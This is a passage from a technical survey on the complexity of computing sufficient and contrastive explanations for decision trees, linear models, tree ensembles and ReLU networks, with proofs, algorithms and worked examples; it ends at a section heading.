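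For networks, the problem is in NP because one can guess the changed input and run the network on it once. To show that it is NP-hard, Barceló and colleagues translate the vertex cover problem into it. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has one with at most k vertices is a standard NP-complete problem. They give each vertex a yes/no feature and write a formula that requires, for every edge, that at least one of its two ends is 1. For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, this is

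(a or b) and (b or c) and (c or a).

A ReLU network can compute this formula. It classifies the all-zeros input as "no", and flipping a set of features changes the output to "yes" exactly when the corresponding vertices form a vertex cover. For the triangle, this takes two flips. A fast method for finding smallest contrastive reasons would therefore also find smallest vertex covers.

The hardness proof needs only a few layers, so it does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues distinguish them using parameterized complexity, which measures how difficulty grows when k is small. Trying every set of k features takes roughly nᵏ steps, but some NP-complete problems have a much faster method. Finding a vertex cover with k vertices, for example, takes about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the graph. Other problems probably have no such method, and theorists sort them into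 a hierarchy of levels. Barceló and colleagues show that finding smallest contrastive reasons moves up one such hierarchy as networks get deeper. If the hierarchy's levels are different, which is unproven, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result also assumes that the weights have few digits.

### Every sufficient reason meets every contrastive reason

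A set S is a robust sufficient reason exactly when S̄, the set of free features, is not a contrastive reason. This follows from the definitions, provided both use the same domain, since S is sufficient if no setting of the free features changes the decision, and S̄ is contrastive if some setting does.

It follows that the robust sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the hitting sets of its contrastive reasons, meaning the sets that share at least one element with every contrastive reason.

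Suppose S is sufficient and C is contrastive. If they shared no feature, we could change the features in C while keeping S fixed, and some such change would change the decision. That contradicts the sufficiency of S, so S and C must share a feature. Conversely, suppose S shares a feature with every contrastive reason. S shares no feature with its complement S̄, so S̄ is not a contrastive reason, and S is therefore sufficient.

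The irreducible sufficient reasons are then the irreducible hitting sets, and the smallest sufficient reasons are the smallest hitting sets. A set that hits every irreducible contrastive reason hits all contrastive reasons, because each contains an irreducible one. The same argument with the roles swapped proves that the contrastive reasons are the hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

In the three-test tree, the contrastive reasons are {X} and {Y,Z}. A hitting set must contain X and at least one of Y and Z, so the minimal hitting sets are {X,Y} and {X,Z}, which are the two irreducible sufficient reasons. In the four-weight model, the weights total 12, so a set is sufficient if it weighs at least 6 and contrastive if it weighs more than 6. No set weighs exactly 6, so the irreducible sufficient reasons and the irreducible contrastive reasons are the same four sets: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and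 {2,3,4}. Any two of these sets overlap, as the theorem implies.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues obtained the theorem from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty devices, where the same relation holds between sets of components that cannot all be working and sets of components whose failure would explain the fault. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the theorem to inputs with missing values. The theorem implies that a feature belongs to some irreducible sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some irreducible contrastive reason, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* states.

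The theorem can also help find overlooked reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips long texts and reads short ones that start a new thread. She reads short follow-ups only if she knows the author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, they conclude that {short, new thread} is the only irreducible sufficient reason, but {short, known author} is another, because the user reads every short text by an author she knows, whether or not the thread is new. The theorem gives both reasons. The prediction changes if the text becomes long, and also if it becomes a follow-up by an unknown author, so the contrastive reasons are {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}.

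The theorem does not hold for forms that are not monotone. In the two-ones classifier with baseline 000, resetting any single feature to 0 changes the decision. A set that hits {1}, {2} and {3} must contain all three features, yet the empty set is a baseline reason.

### From counterexamples to a smallest reason

The smallest robust reasons are the smallest hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, so one way to find a smallest robust reason is to list all the contrastive reasons first. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can compute all the irreducible contrastive reasons of a decision tree in polynomial time. For each leaf with the other class, the procedure collects the features on its path whose values differ from those of x. It then discards every set that contains another. The three-test tree has two leaves labeled no. One requires X = 0 and Z = 1, which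 gives {X}, and the other requires Y = 0 and Z = 0, which gives {Y,Z}.

For other models the list may be far too long, so Ignatiev and colleagues build it only as needed:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find a smallest set h that hits every set on the list.
3. Check whether h is a sufficient reason. If it is, return it.
4. If it is not, the solver supplies a counterexample, an input that agrees with x on h but gets a different class. Add the set of features on which it differs from x to the list, and go back to step 2.

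Every set on the list is a contrastive reason, so every sufficient reason hits all of them. Therefore h is never larger than a smallest sufficient reason, and once h is sufficient, it is a smallest one. If the run stops early, the size of the last h is still a lower bound on the size of every sufficient reason. The algorithm always ends, because h hits every set on the list but not the new one, so no set appears twice.

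In the three-test tree, the first h, the empty set, is not sufficient. The counterexample might be X = 0 with Y and Z unchanged, which adds {X}. The next h is {X}, and the only counterexample that keeps X = 1 has Y = Z = 0, which adds {Y,Z}. The smallest sets that hit both are {X,Y} and {X,Z}. Either one is sufficient, so the algorithm stops after three checks.

The counterexample X = Y = Z = 0 would have been a less helpful first one. It adds the set {X,Y,Z}, which any single feature hits, so it constrains the search very little. Shrinking each set before adding it avoids this problem. Deletion can do the shrinking because contrastive reasons are monotone too, since allowing more features to change never prevents a change in the decision.

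This algorithm can become infeasible in three places. The check in step 3 is hard for neural networks, and the full list can be long. Finding a smallest hitting set in step 2 is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern optimization solvers can do it in practice, and that this route is often faster than searching for a smallest reason directly. For decision trees, only the hitting set problem remains, because checks are fast and the full list is short.

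The list can also grow exponentially, even for a very simple model. For example, one classifier has 21 yes/no features and returns yes when at least 11 of them are 1. For the all-ones input, the sufficient reasons are the sets of at least 11 features. These are also the contrastive reasons, because flipping 11 features leaves only 10 ones. The algorithm can return a set of 11 only after its list rules out every set of 10. Ruling out a set of 10 requires a contrastive reason that shares no features with it, which must consist of the other 11 features, so each of the 352,716 sets of 10 needs its own entry. Deletion finds a smallest reason for the same decision in 21 checks, because every irreducible reason here has 11 features, but it does not prove that no smaller one exists.

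Ignatiev and colleagues compared deletion with the hitting-set algorithm on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, using small networks with a single hidden layer. Within 30 minutes per dataset, deletion explained every input in all 12 datasets, and the hitting-set algorithm did so in 9. On those 9, the hitting-set algorithm's reasons were 0.1 to 2 features shorter on average, but it took about 2 to 48 times as long. They call the overall advantage of smallest reasons questionable, which seems fair when the saving is one feature in ten. On the handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, deletion took about 53 seconds per image and kept 64 percent of the pixels on average. The hitting-set algorithm did not find a smallest reason for any image within an hour.

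## Robust reasons for decision trees and linear models

Throughout this section, the free features can take any possible value. For decision trees and linear models, checking whether a set of features is a robust reason takes time proportional to the size of the model, so deletion finds an irreducible robust reason quickly. A smallest reason can also be found quickly for a linear model, but finding one for a decision tree is NP-hard.

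### Checking a set against a tree

To check whether a set of features S is a sufficient reason, Barceló and colleagues prune the tree. At every node that tests a feature in S, they delete the branch that x does not follow, and they keep both branches at all other nodes. S is a sufficient reason exactly when no leaf of the other class can still be reached from the root, which can be determined in a single pass over the tree.

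The input to the three-test tree is X = Y = Z = 1. If we fix {X,Y}, the X and Y nodes each lose their branch for 0, while both branches at Z remain. The two remaining leaves are both labeled yes, so {X,Y} is sufficient. If we fix only Z, the branch for Z = 0 disappears, but the leaf for X = 0 remains and is labeled no, so {Z} is not sufficient.

The pruning is correct because no path tests the same feature twice, so each remaining leaf is reached by at least one input. Trees with numeric features often do test a feature twice on the same path, for example by comparing age with 40 and later with 18. A leaf is then reachable only if a single value of the feature meets all the conditions on its path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, point out that some recent learning programs produce trees with paths that no input can follow.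 These paths must be removed first, because a check that treats their leaves as reachable could reject a sufficient set.

Deletion can skip many of its checks on a tree, because the features on the path of x are always sufficient by themselves. We can discard all the other features at the start and then check each feature on the path once.

### The decision path is often a poor reason

People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out its path. The path always gives a sufficient reason, but it may include features that don't matter. Suppose a tree tests x₁ first, then tests x₂ on both branches and returns the value of x₂. Every path contains x₁, which has no effect on the decision.

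That tree is badly built, but good trees have the same problem. The tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a text needs all three of its tests. Yet for a short follow-up by a known author, the path tests length, thread and author, and the thread test is redundant because the user reads every short text by an author she knows.

Izza and colleagues prove that the redundancy can be arbitrarily large even in the smallest tree for a function. One example is a classifier that returns yes when at least one of n features is 1. Its smallest tree tests the features one after another and stops at the first 1. If only the last feature is 1, the path contains all n features, although the last one is a sufficient reason by itself. Izza and colleagues also prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundant paths.

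In experiments, they found redundant features in trees from textbooks and research papers, and in trees that several learning algorithms built from a wide range of datasets. Trees that are provably optimal in size had them too. One path in an optimal tree for tic-tac-toe boards tests five squares, three of which are redundant. Removing the redundant features took negligible time.

Izza and colleagues show that a doctor who reads a diagnosis off a decision tree's path may pay attention to symptoms that made no difference. They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too strong, since their own algorithms shorten the paths with very little computation.

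Removing redundant features from the path does not always give a smallest reason, because a reason can use features that the path never tests. In the three-test tree, {X,Y} is a reason, though the path tests only Z and X. The difference in size can be large. For example, suppose a classifier returns yes if a, b and c are all 1, or if w is 1. Its tree tests a, then b, then c, and tests w only after it finds a 0. For the all-ones input, the path contains a, b and c. None of the three is redundant, because if we free any one of them, both it and w could be 0 and the classifier would return no, but {w} alone is also a sufficient reason.

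### When the smallest reason is easy, and why it usually isn't

If every feature appears at only one node, we can find the size of a smallest reason by working from the leaves up. A leaf with the same class as x costs 0, and a leaf with the other class costs infinity. At an internal node there are two options:

- Fix the feature. This costs 1 plus the cost of the child that x leads to.
- Leave the feature free. This costs the sum of the costs of both children, since the input could now go either way.

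We count the features required if the node's feature is fixed and if it is left free, and use the smaller count. In the three-test tree, the X node and the Y node each require one feature. At the root, fixing Z requires two features, X and Z, and leaving Z free also requires two, X and Y. The smallest reasons are therefore {X,Z} and {X,Y}.

This calculation fails when a feature appears in several parts of the tree. Fixing the feature once then helps in all of them, but the sum counts it each time. Arenas and colleagues correct for this when there is little overlap. They count the features that each subtree shares with the rest of the tree, and call the largest such count the split number. If the split number is at most some constant, a smallest reason can be found in polynomial time.

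Barceló and colleagues prove that, for decision trees in general, deciding whether there is a reason with at most k features is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one can guess a set of features and check it quickly. They show that it is NP-hard by reducing the dominating set problem to it. A dominating set in a directed graph is a set D of vertices such that every vertex outside D has an incoming arrow from a vertex in D. Deciding whether there is a dominating set with at most k vertices is NP-complete even for graphs without cycles.

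The translation works as follows:

1. List the vertices so that every arrow points from an earlier vertex to a later one. This is possible because the graph has no cycles.
2. Give each vertex a yes/no feature. The tree tests these features from the last vertex to the first, and continues as long as it finds only ones. If all of them are 1, it returns yes.
3. At the first 0, say at vertex v, the tree stops going down the list. It tests the vertices with an arrow into v instead, and returns yes if at least one of them is 1.
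4. The input to explain is all ones.

The vertices tested in step 3 come before v in the list, so the path has not tested them yet, and no path tests a feature twice.

For the three-vertex graph a → b → c, the tree tests c first. If c = 0, it returns the value of b. If c = 1, it tests b and then returns the value of a either way. The dominating sets with two vertices are {a,b} and {a,c}, and these are also the sufficient reasons with two features. {b,c} is not sufficient, because the tree returns no if a = 0 and the other two are 1.

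The same holds for every such graph. If D is a dominating set and we fix its features at 1, the first 0 the tree reaches is at a vertex outside D. That vertex has an arrow coming in from D, so the tree reads a 1 and returns yes. If D is not a dominating set, some vertex v outside D has no arrow coming in from D. We can then set v and the free features before it to 0, and everything after it to 1. The tree reaches its first 0 at v, reads only zeros among the vertices with arrows into v, and returns no.

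### Small or nearly smallest reasons

Even if the tree is large, we might only be interested in very small reasons. For this case, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, check every set of at most k features. This takes polynomial time for fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. For a tree over 784 pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion sets of five features. Arenas and colleagues remark that the problem is W[2]-hard when the size of the reason is the parameter, so theorists don't expect an algorithm whose exponent is independent of k, like the one for vertex cover.

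Another option is to accept a reason that is larger than necessary. For a tree, one can list the irreducible contrastive reasons in polynomial time, then look for a small hitting set. A greedy method repeatedly picks the feature that appears in the most sets not yet hit. By a standard result, it returns at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number of features, where m is the number of sets. If 500 leaves have the other class, the reason is at most about seven times the minimum size. Arenas and colleagues note that limits on approximation carry over from the set cover problem, for which a logarithmic factor is essentially the best possible unless P = NP.

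The prospects are much worse if the reason only has to preserve the decision with some probability. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, considers trees over n yes/no features, with all settings of the free features equally likely. He proves that, for every ε > 0, no polynomial-time method can tell these two cases apart:

- Some set of at most n^ε features keeps the decision with probability at least 1 − ε.
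- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features keeps the decision with probability even ε.

For example, if n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, 10 features are enough for a probability of 75 percent in the first case, while in the second no set with fewer than 9,990 features reaches 25 percent. The proof assumes that SAT cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time (n raised to some power of log n), which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. The theorem does not extend to robust reasons, because the greedy method could distinguish two cases that differ this much.

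### Smallest reasons with a SAT solver

NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice, because SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment that makes a formula true, work well on many large formulas. Arenas and colleagues translate the search for a smallest reason into such a formula. It has one variable for each feature, which is true if the feature is fixed, and one for each node of the tree, which is true if the node can be reached. The formula requires four things:

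1. The root is reachable.
2. At most k features are fixed.
3. No leaf of the other class is reachable.
4. If a node is reachable and its feature is free, both of its children are reachable. If its feature is fixed, the child that x leads to is reachable.

An assignment that meets all four conditions gives a reason with at most k features. The number of clauses grows only in proportion to nk plus the size of the tree. To find the smallest k that works, Arenas and colleagues start with a small k and keep doubling it, because a formula with k near n/2 can take longer to solve than all the others combined.

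They tested this on MNIST, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to black or white. The trees classified each image as the digit 1 or not. They ran every test on a laptop, and each figure below is an average over ten images.

| Leaves | Accuracy | Pixels, "not a 1" | Time | Pixels, "a 1" | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 3.6 | 0.17 s | 17.0 | 1.2 s |
| 300 | 99.3% | 4.4 | 0.33 s | 31.2 | 1.6 s |
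| 500 | 99.3% | 5.8 | 0.50 s | 43.6 | 2.6 s |

So NP-completeness is no obstacle for trees of this size. The hitting-set algorithm failed on neural networks for the same digit dataset, but the tasks and methods differed, so the comparison is rough.

The size of the reasons is a bigger problem than the time needed to compute them. About 4 to 6 pixels are enough to guarantee that the tree classifies an image as "not a 1", but guaranteeing "a 1" takes up to 44. These reasons are already the smallest possible, so no method can shorten them. Larger trees make them longer, sometimes without improving accuracy. When the tree grows from 300 to 500 leaves, the reasons for "a 1" grow from 31 to 44 pixels, while accuracy stays at 99.3 percent.

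### Linear models: sort and add

For a linear model, we can calculate the worst case directly. Suppose the model returns yes when the weighted sum of the features, each 0 or 1, reaches a threshold t, and x gets a yes. A free feature does the most damage when it is 0 if its weight is positive, and when it is 1 if its weight is negative. The lowest total that an input can have when it agrees with x on S is therefore

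worst(S) = Σ_{i∈S} wᵢxᵢ + Σ_{i∉S} min(0, wᵢ).

S is a sufficient reason exactly when worst(S) ≥ t. This takes one pass over the weights.

Fixing feature i raises the worst case by

gᵢ = wᵢxᵢ − min(0, wᵢ),

whatever else is in the set. If the value of the feature supports the decision, this gain is the absolute value of the weight. If the feature already has its worst value, the gain is 0. We can therefore write

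worst(S) = worst(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} gᵢ.

We can find a smallest reason by sorting the features by gain and fixing them, largest first, until the lowest possible total reaches t. No set of k features can gain more than the first k in this order, so if those k are not sufficient, no set of k features is. Barceló and colleagues prove this by an exchange argument. When the decision is no, the method is the same, except that we stop once the highest possible total is below t.

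In the four-weight model, the threshold is 6 and the worst case with nothing fixed is 0. For the all-ones input, the gains are 5, 3, 2 and 2. Fixing feature 1 raises the worst case to 5, and fixing feature 2 as well raises it to 8, which is above the threshold, so {1,2} is a smallest reason. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), which also gets a yes, the gains are 5, 0, 2 and 2. Feature 2 has the second-largest weight, but it is already 0, so fixing it gains nothing. The smallest reasons for this input are {1,3} and {1,4}.

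Sorting also works on the 21-feature classifier that the hitting-set algorithm fails on. That classifier is a linear model with equal weights, so for the all-ones input the sorting method can take any 11 features and stop.

Numeric features require only a small change. If feature i can range from λᵢ to μᵢ, its worst contribution is the smaller of wᵢλᵢ and wᵢμᵢ, and its gain is its actual contribution minus this worst contribution. A feature with a large weight can therefore have a small gain if its value in x is close to its worst value.

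A smallest reason is therefore easier to find for linear models than for trees, unless P = NP. But counting the settings that keep a decision is easy for trees and #P-complete for linear models, so Barceló and colleagues do not conclude that linear models are more interpretable in general.

### Listing every irreducible reason

A person who finds one reason unhelpful may want to see others. There can be exponentially many, as the 21-feature classifier shows, so no method can always list them all quickly. A method can still have polynomial delay, meaning that it takes at most polynomial time to produce each new reason. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) studied this task in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*.

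A simple way to do it for a linear model starts from the same sorted list. Go through the features from the largest gain to the smallest, and at each one try both including it and skipping it. Two rules keep the search short:

- Stop and output the set as soon as the worst case reaches t.
- Skip a feature only if the features still to come could bring the worst case up to t without it.

Every set in the output is irreducible, because the last feature added has the smallest gain in the set and the worst case was below t without it. Removing any other feature would lower the worst case at least as much. By the second rule, every partial choice leads to at least one reason, so the search never spends long in a branch that contains none.

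In the four-weight model with the all-ones input, the search first includes feature 1, which leads to {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. It next skips feature 1, which is allowed because the other three weights add up to 7. It must then include all three remaining features, which gives {2,3,4}. Every other attempt to skip a feature leaves too little weight.

### Beyond linear models: minimizing a score

The linear check finds the lowest score the free features can produce, and the same idea works for many other classifiers. *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) considers classifiers that return yes when a score exceeds a threshold. If the score can be minimized in polynomial time with any set of features held fixed, deletion finds an irreducible reason for a yes in polynomial time. Explaining a no requires maximizing the score instead.

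Monotone classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the score, meet both conditions. The score is lowest when every free feature takes its lowest value and highest when every free feature takes its highest. The formula can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is quick to evaluate.

For other classifiers, one answer can be much harder to explain than the other. One example is a classifier that returns yes when an input meets at least one rule in a list, where each rule requires certain values for certain features. A no is easy to explain because a set of features guarantees it when the set contains, for every rule, a feature whose value violates that rule. Explaining a yes is hard because different rules may cover different settings of the features outside the set, and deciding whether the rules together cover every setting is coNP-complete.

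Cooper and Marques-Silva also prove a converse. Suppose that fixing some features of any classifier in a family gives another classifier in the family. If no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether classifiers in the family always return yes, then none can find irreducible reasons for a yes. The empty set is an irreducible reason for a yes exactly when the classifier always returns yes, so an algorithm that finds irreducible reasons could also be used to check this.

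### Combining trees or linear models

People often combine many trees into one classifier, such as a random forest, which takes a majority vote, or boosted trees, which weight the votes differently. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how combining models affects how hard explanations are to compute. For ensembles of trees or linear models, checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete and finding a smallest one becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same classes as for ReLU networks.

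The difficulty arises because a vote can imitate a list of rules. Given m rules, we can build one small tree for each, which returns yes if the rule is met, and add m − 1 trees that always return yes. A majority of the 2m − 1 votes is m, so the forest returns yes exactly when at least one rule is met. Deciding whether the rules cover every case is coNP-complete even if each rule mentions only three features, so the difficulty remains even when each tree has only three tests. The same construction works with linear models, because a linear model can also express a rule with three features.

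Reducing the number of trees does help. One can check a set against k trees by going through every combination of one leaf per tree and testing whether some input that agrees with x on the fixed features reaches all k leaves. The set is sufficient if the votes from every reachable combination give the same decision as x. If each tree has at most m leaves, there are at most mᵏ combinations. That is a million for 3 trees with 100 leaves each, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100 trees with 8 leaves each. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise anyone who cares about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. They set aside whether the smaller ensemble would be as accurate, though accuracy often matters more to the people choosing the ensemble.

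Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is already hard when two linear models vote. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the given whole numbers add up to exactly T. Each number has a yes/no feature that marks whether it is chosen. One model returns yes if the chosen numbers add up to at least T, and the other returns yes if they add up to at most T. A tie counts as no, so the pair returns yes only when the sum is exactly T. The empty set is then a sufficient reason for a no exactly when no selection of numbers adds up to T, and deciding that is coNP-complete. With five linear models, finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

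The hardness result for two models depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can process the features one at a time and keep a table of every pair of totals the two models can reach, which takes polynomial time. The hardness result for many small models voting together does not depend on large weights, since each model needs only weights of 1 or −1.

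| Classifier | Checking | Irreducible reason | Smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | polynomial | NP-complete |
| One linear model | linear time | polynomial | polynomial |
| A fixed number of trees | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Many small trees | coNP-complete | not polynomial unless P = NP | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Two linear models | coNP-complete | not polynomial unless P = NP | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five models |

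## Robust reasons for neural networks

A vote among many small trees is hard to explain because it can represent a list of rules. A ReLU network can represent any Boolean formula, so it is at least as hard to explain. Checking whether a set of features is a robust reason for a network's decision is coNP-complete, and finding a smallest robust reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. But network verification programs can find robust reasons for image classifiers with up to a few million weights if the pixels outside the reason can change only very slightly.

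### Building a network from a formula

A single ReLU can compute "not" or the "and" of two inputs. With m inputs, relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) is 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. "Or" needs no unit of its own, because "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". Barceló and colleagues turn any formula into a standard network in three steps:

1. Replace each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula with these units.
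2. Arrange the units in layers. A unit can only read the layer just before it, so a value needed later has to pass through units that compute relu(x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.
3. Give weight 0 to every connection that the formula doesn't use, and return yes if the last unit's output is at least 1/2.

The three-test tree computes (Z and X) or (not Z and Y). Its first layer has three units:

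relu(Z + X − 1), relu(1 − Z), relu(Y).

The first layer computes "Z and X", "not Z", and a copy of Y. The second layer copies the first of these values and combines the other two into "not Z and Y". The remaining layers compute the "or" of the second layer's two values. For X = Y = Z = 1, the first layer gives 1, 0 and 1, the second gives 1 and 0, and the network returns yes, as the tree does. The copies add at most one unit per layer for each connection in the formula, so the translation takes polynomial time.

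### Checking a set is robustness verification

A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. If we had a fast algorithm for checking robust reasons, we could also decide this quickly. We would translate the formula into a network and run it on the all-zeros input. If the network returns no, the formula is not a tautology. If it returns yes, we would check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for that yes. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the network returns yes for every input, that is, when the formula is a tautology.

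Checking whether a set is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard, and it is in coNP because a single counterexample proves that the set is not sufficient. Finding an irreducible reason is also infeasible in the worst case, because a tautology's only irreducible reason is the empty set.

Engineers were already working on the same problem to rule out adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that get a different class. Robustness verification means proving that none exists within a distance ε of x. If each feature can change by up to ε, the verifier has to check every input whose features lie between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. A proof that they all get the same class also proves that the empty set is a robust reason on that ball. To check a larger set S, we shrink the interval of each feature in S to the single value xᵢ and run the same program. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself,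 Briefly!*, therefore treat checking a robust reason and verifying robustness as the same task. If there are more than two classes, the verifier can check each of the other classes in turn.

### Why finding a smallest reason is harder than checking

Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard by a reduction from Shortest Implicant Core, which Christopher Umans proved to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. That problem concerns formulas that join terms with "or", where each term joins variables or negated variables with "and". Giving the variables in one term the values it requires makes the whole formula true, so every term is an implicant. The task is to decide whether at most k of the values in the last term are enough to guarantee that the formula is true.

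The problem closely resembles the search for a smallest reason, with the last term in place of the input. But a term can leave out some variables, while an input has a value for every feature, and the extra features can provide a shortcut. For example, let k = 3 and take the formula

(z and a and b) or (not z and c and d) or (a and b and c and d).

No three values from the last term are enough to guarantee that the formula is true. If a, b and c are 1, the formula is still false when z = 0 and d = 0, and the other three choices fail in a similar way, so the correct answer is no. But if we translate the formula into a network and explain the input in which all five variables are 1, {z, a, b} is a sufficient reason with three features, so the answer for the network is yes. If z is 0 in the input instead, {z, c, d} is a sufficient reason, so the answer is still yes.

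Barceló and colleagues solve this problem by replacing each variable that is missing from the last term with k + 1 copies. In the example, k is 3, so z becomes z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄. They write the formula four times, using a different copy each time, and require all four versions to be true. A reason with at most three features must leave at least one copy free, say z₂. The version with z₂ has to be true whatever value z₂ takes, so the fixed features among a, b, c and d must guarantee the original formula on their own. No three of them do, so the answer is now correctly no. Conversely, any values from the last term that guarantee the original formula also guarantee all four versions.

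The new formula is no longer an "or" of terms, but a network can encode any formula. The new formula is only k + 1 times as long as the original, and k is smaller than the number of values in the last term. The search for a smallest reason is also in Σ₂ᵖ, so it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Features with real values

These proofs assume that every feature is 0 or 1, but most networks take real numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel. Both halves of the argument then need repair. A counterexample might have infinitely many digits, so we cannot guess it and write it down, and the units that imitate logic stop working for inputs between 0 and 1. Bassan and colleagues solve both problems.

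The proof for real-valued features uses a technique that Sälzer and Lange developed for network verification, which is to guess which ReLUs are active instead of guessing the input. An active unit receives a number that is at least 0 and passes it on, while an inactive one receives a number that is at most 0 and returns 0. Once we know which units are active, every score is a weighted sum of the features and each of these conditions is linear. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether any input meets all the conditions and gets a different class. A list of active units is therefore short evidence that a set is not sufficient, which puts checking in coNP for real-valued features too.

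Consider the network with the score

1 − relu(x₃ − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)),

which returns yes when the score is at least 1/2. Each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). To test whether {2} is sufficient, guess that the inner unit is inactive and the outer one is active. With x₂ = 1, an inactive inner unit requires x₁ = 0, and the score is then 1 − x₃. Any x₃ above 1/2 gives a no, so {2} is not sufficient. If we fix features 1 and 2 instead, the inner unit always gives 1, the outer one always gives 0, and the score stays at 1, so {1,2} is sufficient. Two units have only four patterns of activity. A network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a proof of sufficiency has to rule out all of them.

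To extend the hardness proof, Bassan and colleagues build a network that returns the original class on every input that is not made up of zeros and ones. They add units that compute

d(x) = | |x − 1/2| − 1/2 |,

which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive for every other number. ReLUs can compute this because |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t). Let o be the output of the network for 0/1 inputs, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In simplified form, the new network returns yes if

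|o| + d(x₁) + … + d(xₙ) > 0,

and no if the sum is exactly 0. A no therefore requires every feature to be 0 or 1 and the old network to return no. Since the explained input gets a yes, the only possible counterexamples are the old ones, and the sufficient reasons stay the same.

The proof also works on a ball large enough to include every 0/1 input. Smaller balls are no easier in the worst case, because the first layer can magnify each feature so that a change of 0.01 has the effect of a change of 1. However, the new network returns "no" only at isolated points and "yes" everywhere around them. Trained networks are unlikely to behave like this, so the theorem is weak evidence about how hard they are to explain.

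### Nearly smallest reasons

For a decision tree, a greedy method always finds a reason within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. For neural networks, however, Bassan and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 (here a small constant, not a radius), it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to find a robust reason at most n^(1/2−ε) times as large as the smallest one, where n is the number of features. To illustrate the scale, the square root of n is 28 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and 100 for an input with 10,000 features, though the theorem concerns growth as n increases.

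The proof starts from another result by Umans, that Shortest Implicant Core is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε). Copying the variables increases their number from n to at most n(k + 1) ≤ n². A method that could approximate the smallest reason for a network with N = n² features within a factor of N^(1/2−ε) would therefore approximate Shortest Implicant Core within n^(1−2ε), which is better than Umans's result allows.

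Faster verification would not remove this limit. If a verifier could check any set in a single step, deletion would be a polynomial-time method with an NP oracle. Complexity theorists believe such methods cannot solve Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems. If so, no quick rule for choosing the deletion order can guarantee a reason close to the smallest, even with a perfect verifier.

### A deletion run with a verifier

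Deletion works with a verifier in the same way as with any other checker. Take the network with two ReLUs again, explain the input (1, 1, 1), and try to remove the features in the order 3, 1, 2:

1. With feature 3 free, the verifier proves that the score stays at 1, so we remove feature 3.
2. With feature 1 free as well, the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 1, 1), which scores 0, so we keep feature 1.
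3. With feature 2 free instead, it finds (1, 0, 1), which also scores 0, so we keep feature 2.

The result, {1,2}, is irreducible. On larger networks, the verifier may also run out of time or be unable to decide. The procedure then has to keep the feature, because removing it might make the set insufficient. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that the procedure would have removed with a better verifier.

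Verifiers often fail to decide because they calculate bounds instead of checking every pattern of active and inactive units. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example with three features between 0 and 1, three hidden units and two classes. The input (0, 1, 1) scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. The first hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so fixing features 2 and 3 at 1 keeps its value between 3 and 5. The second unit has the same range, and the third stays between 6 and 7. Putting these ranges into the next layer gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so {2,3} is sufficient.

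The empty set is sufficient for this network, because class 2 is 10 points ahead when all the features are 0, and raising any feature adds at least as much to its score as to class 1's. The bounds can't be used to prove this. With no features fixed, the ranges are 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2, which overlap, and comparing them ignores that the two scores vary together. Bassan and colleagues present {3} as a minimal reason, but it is minimal only among the sets that can be proved sufficient with these bounds.

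### Checking on a smaller network

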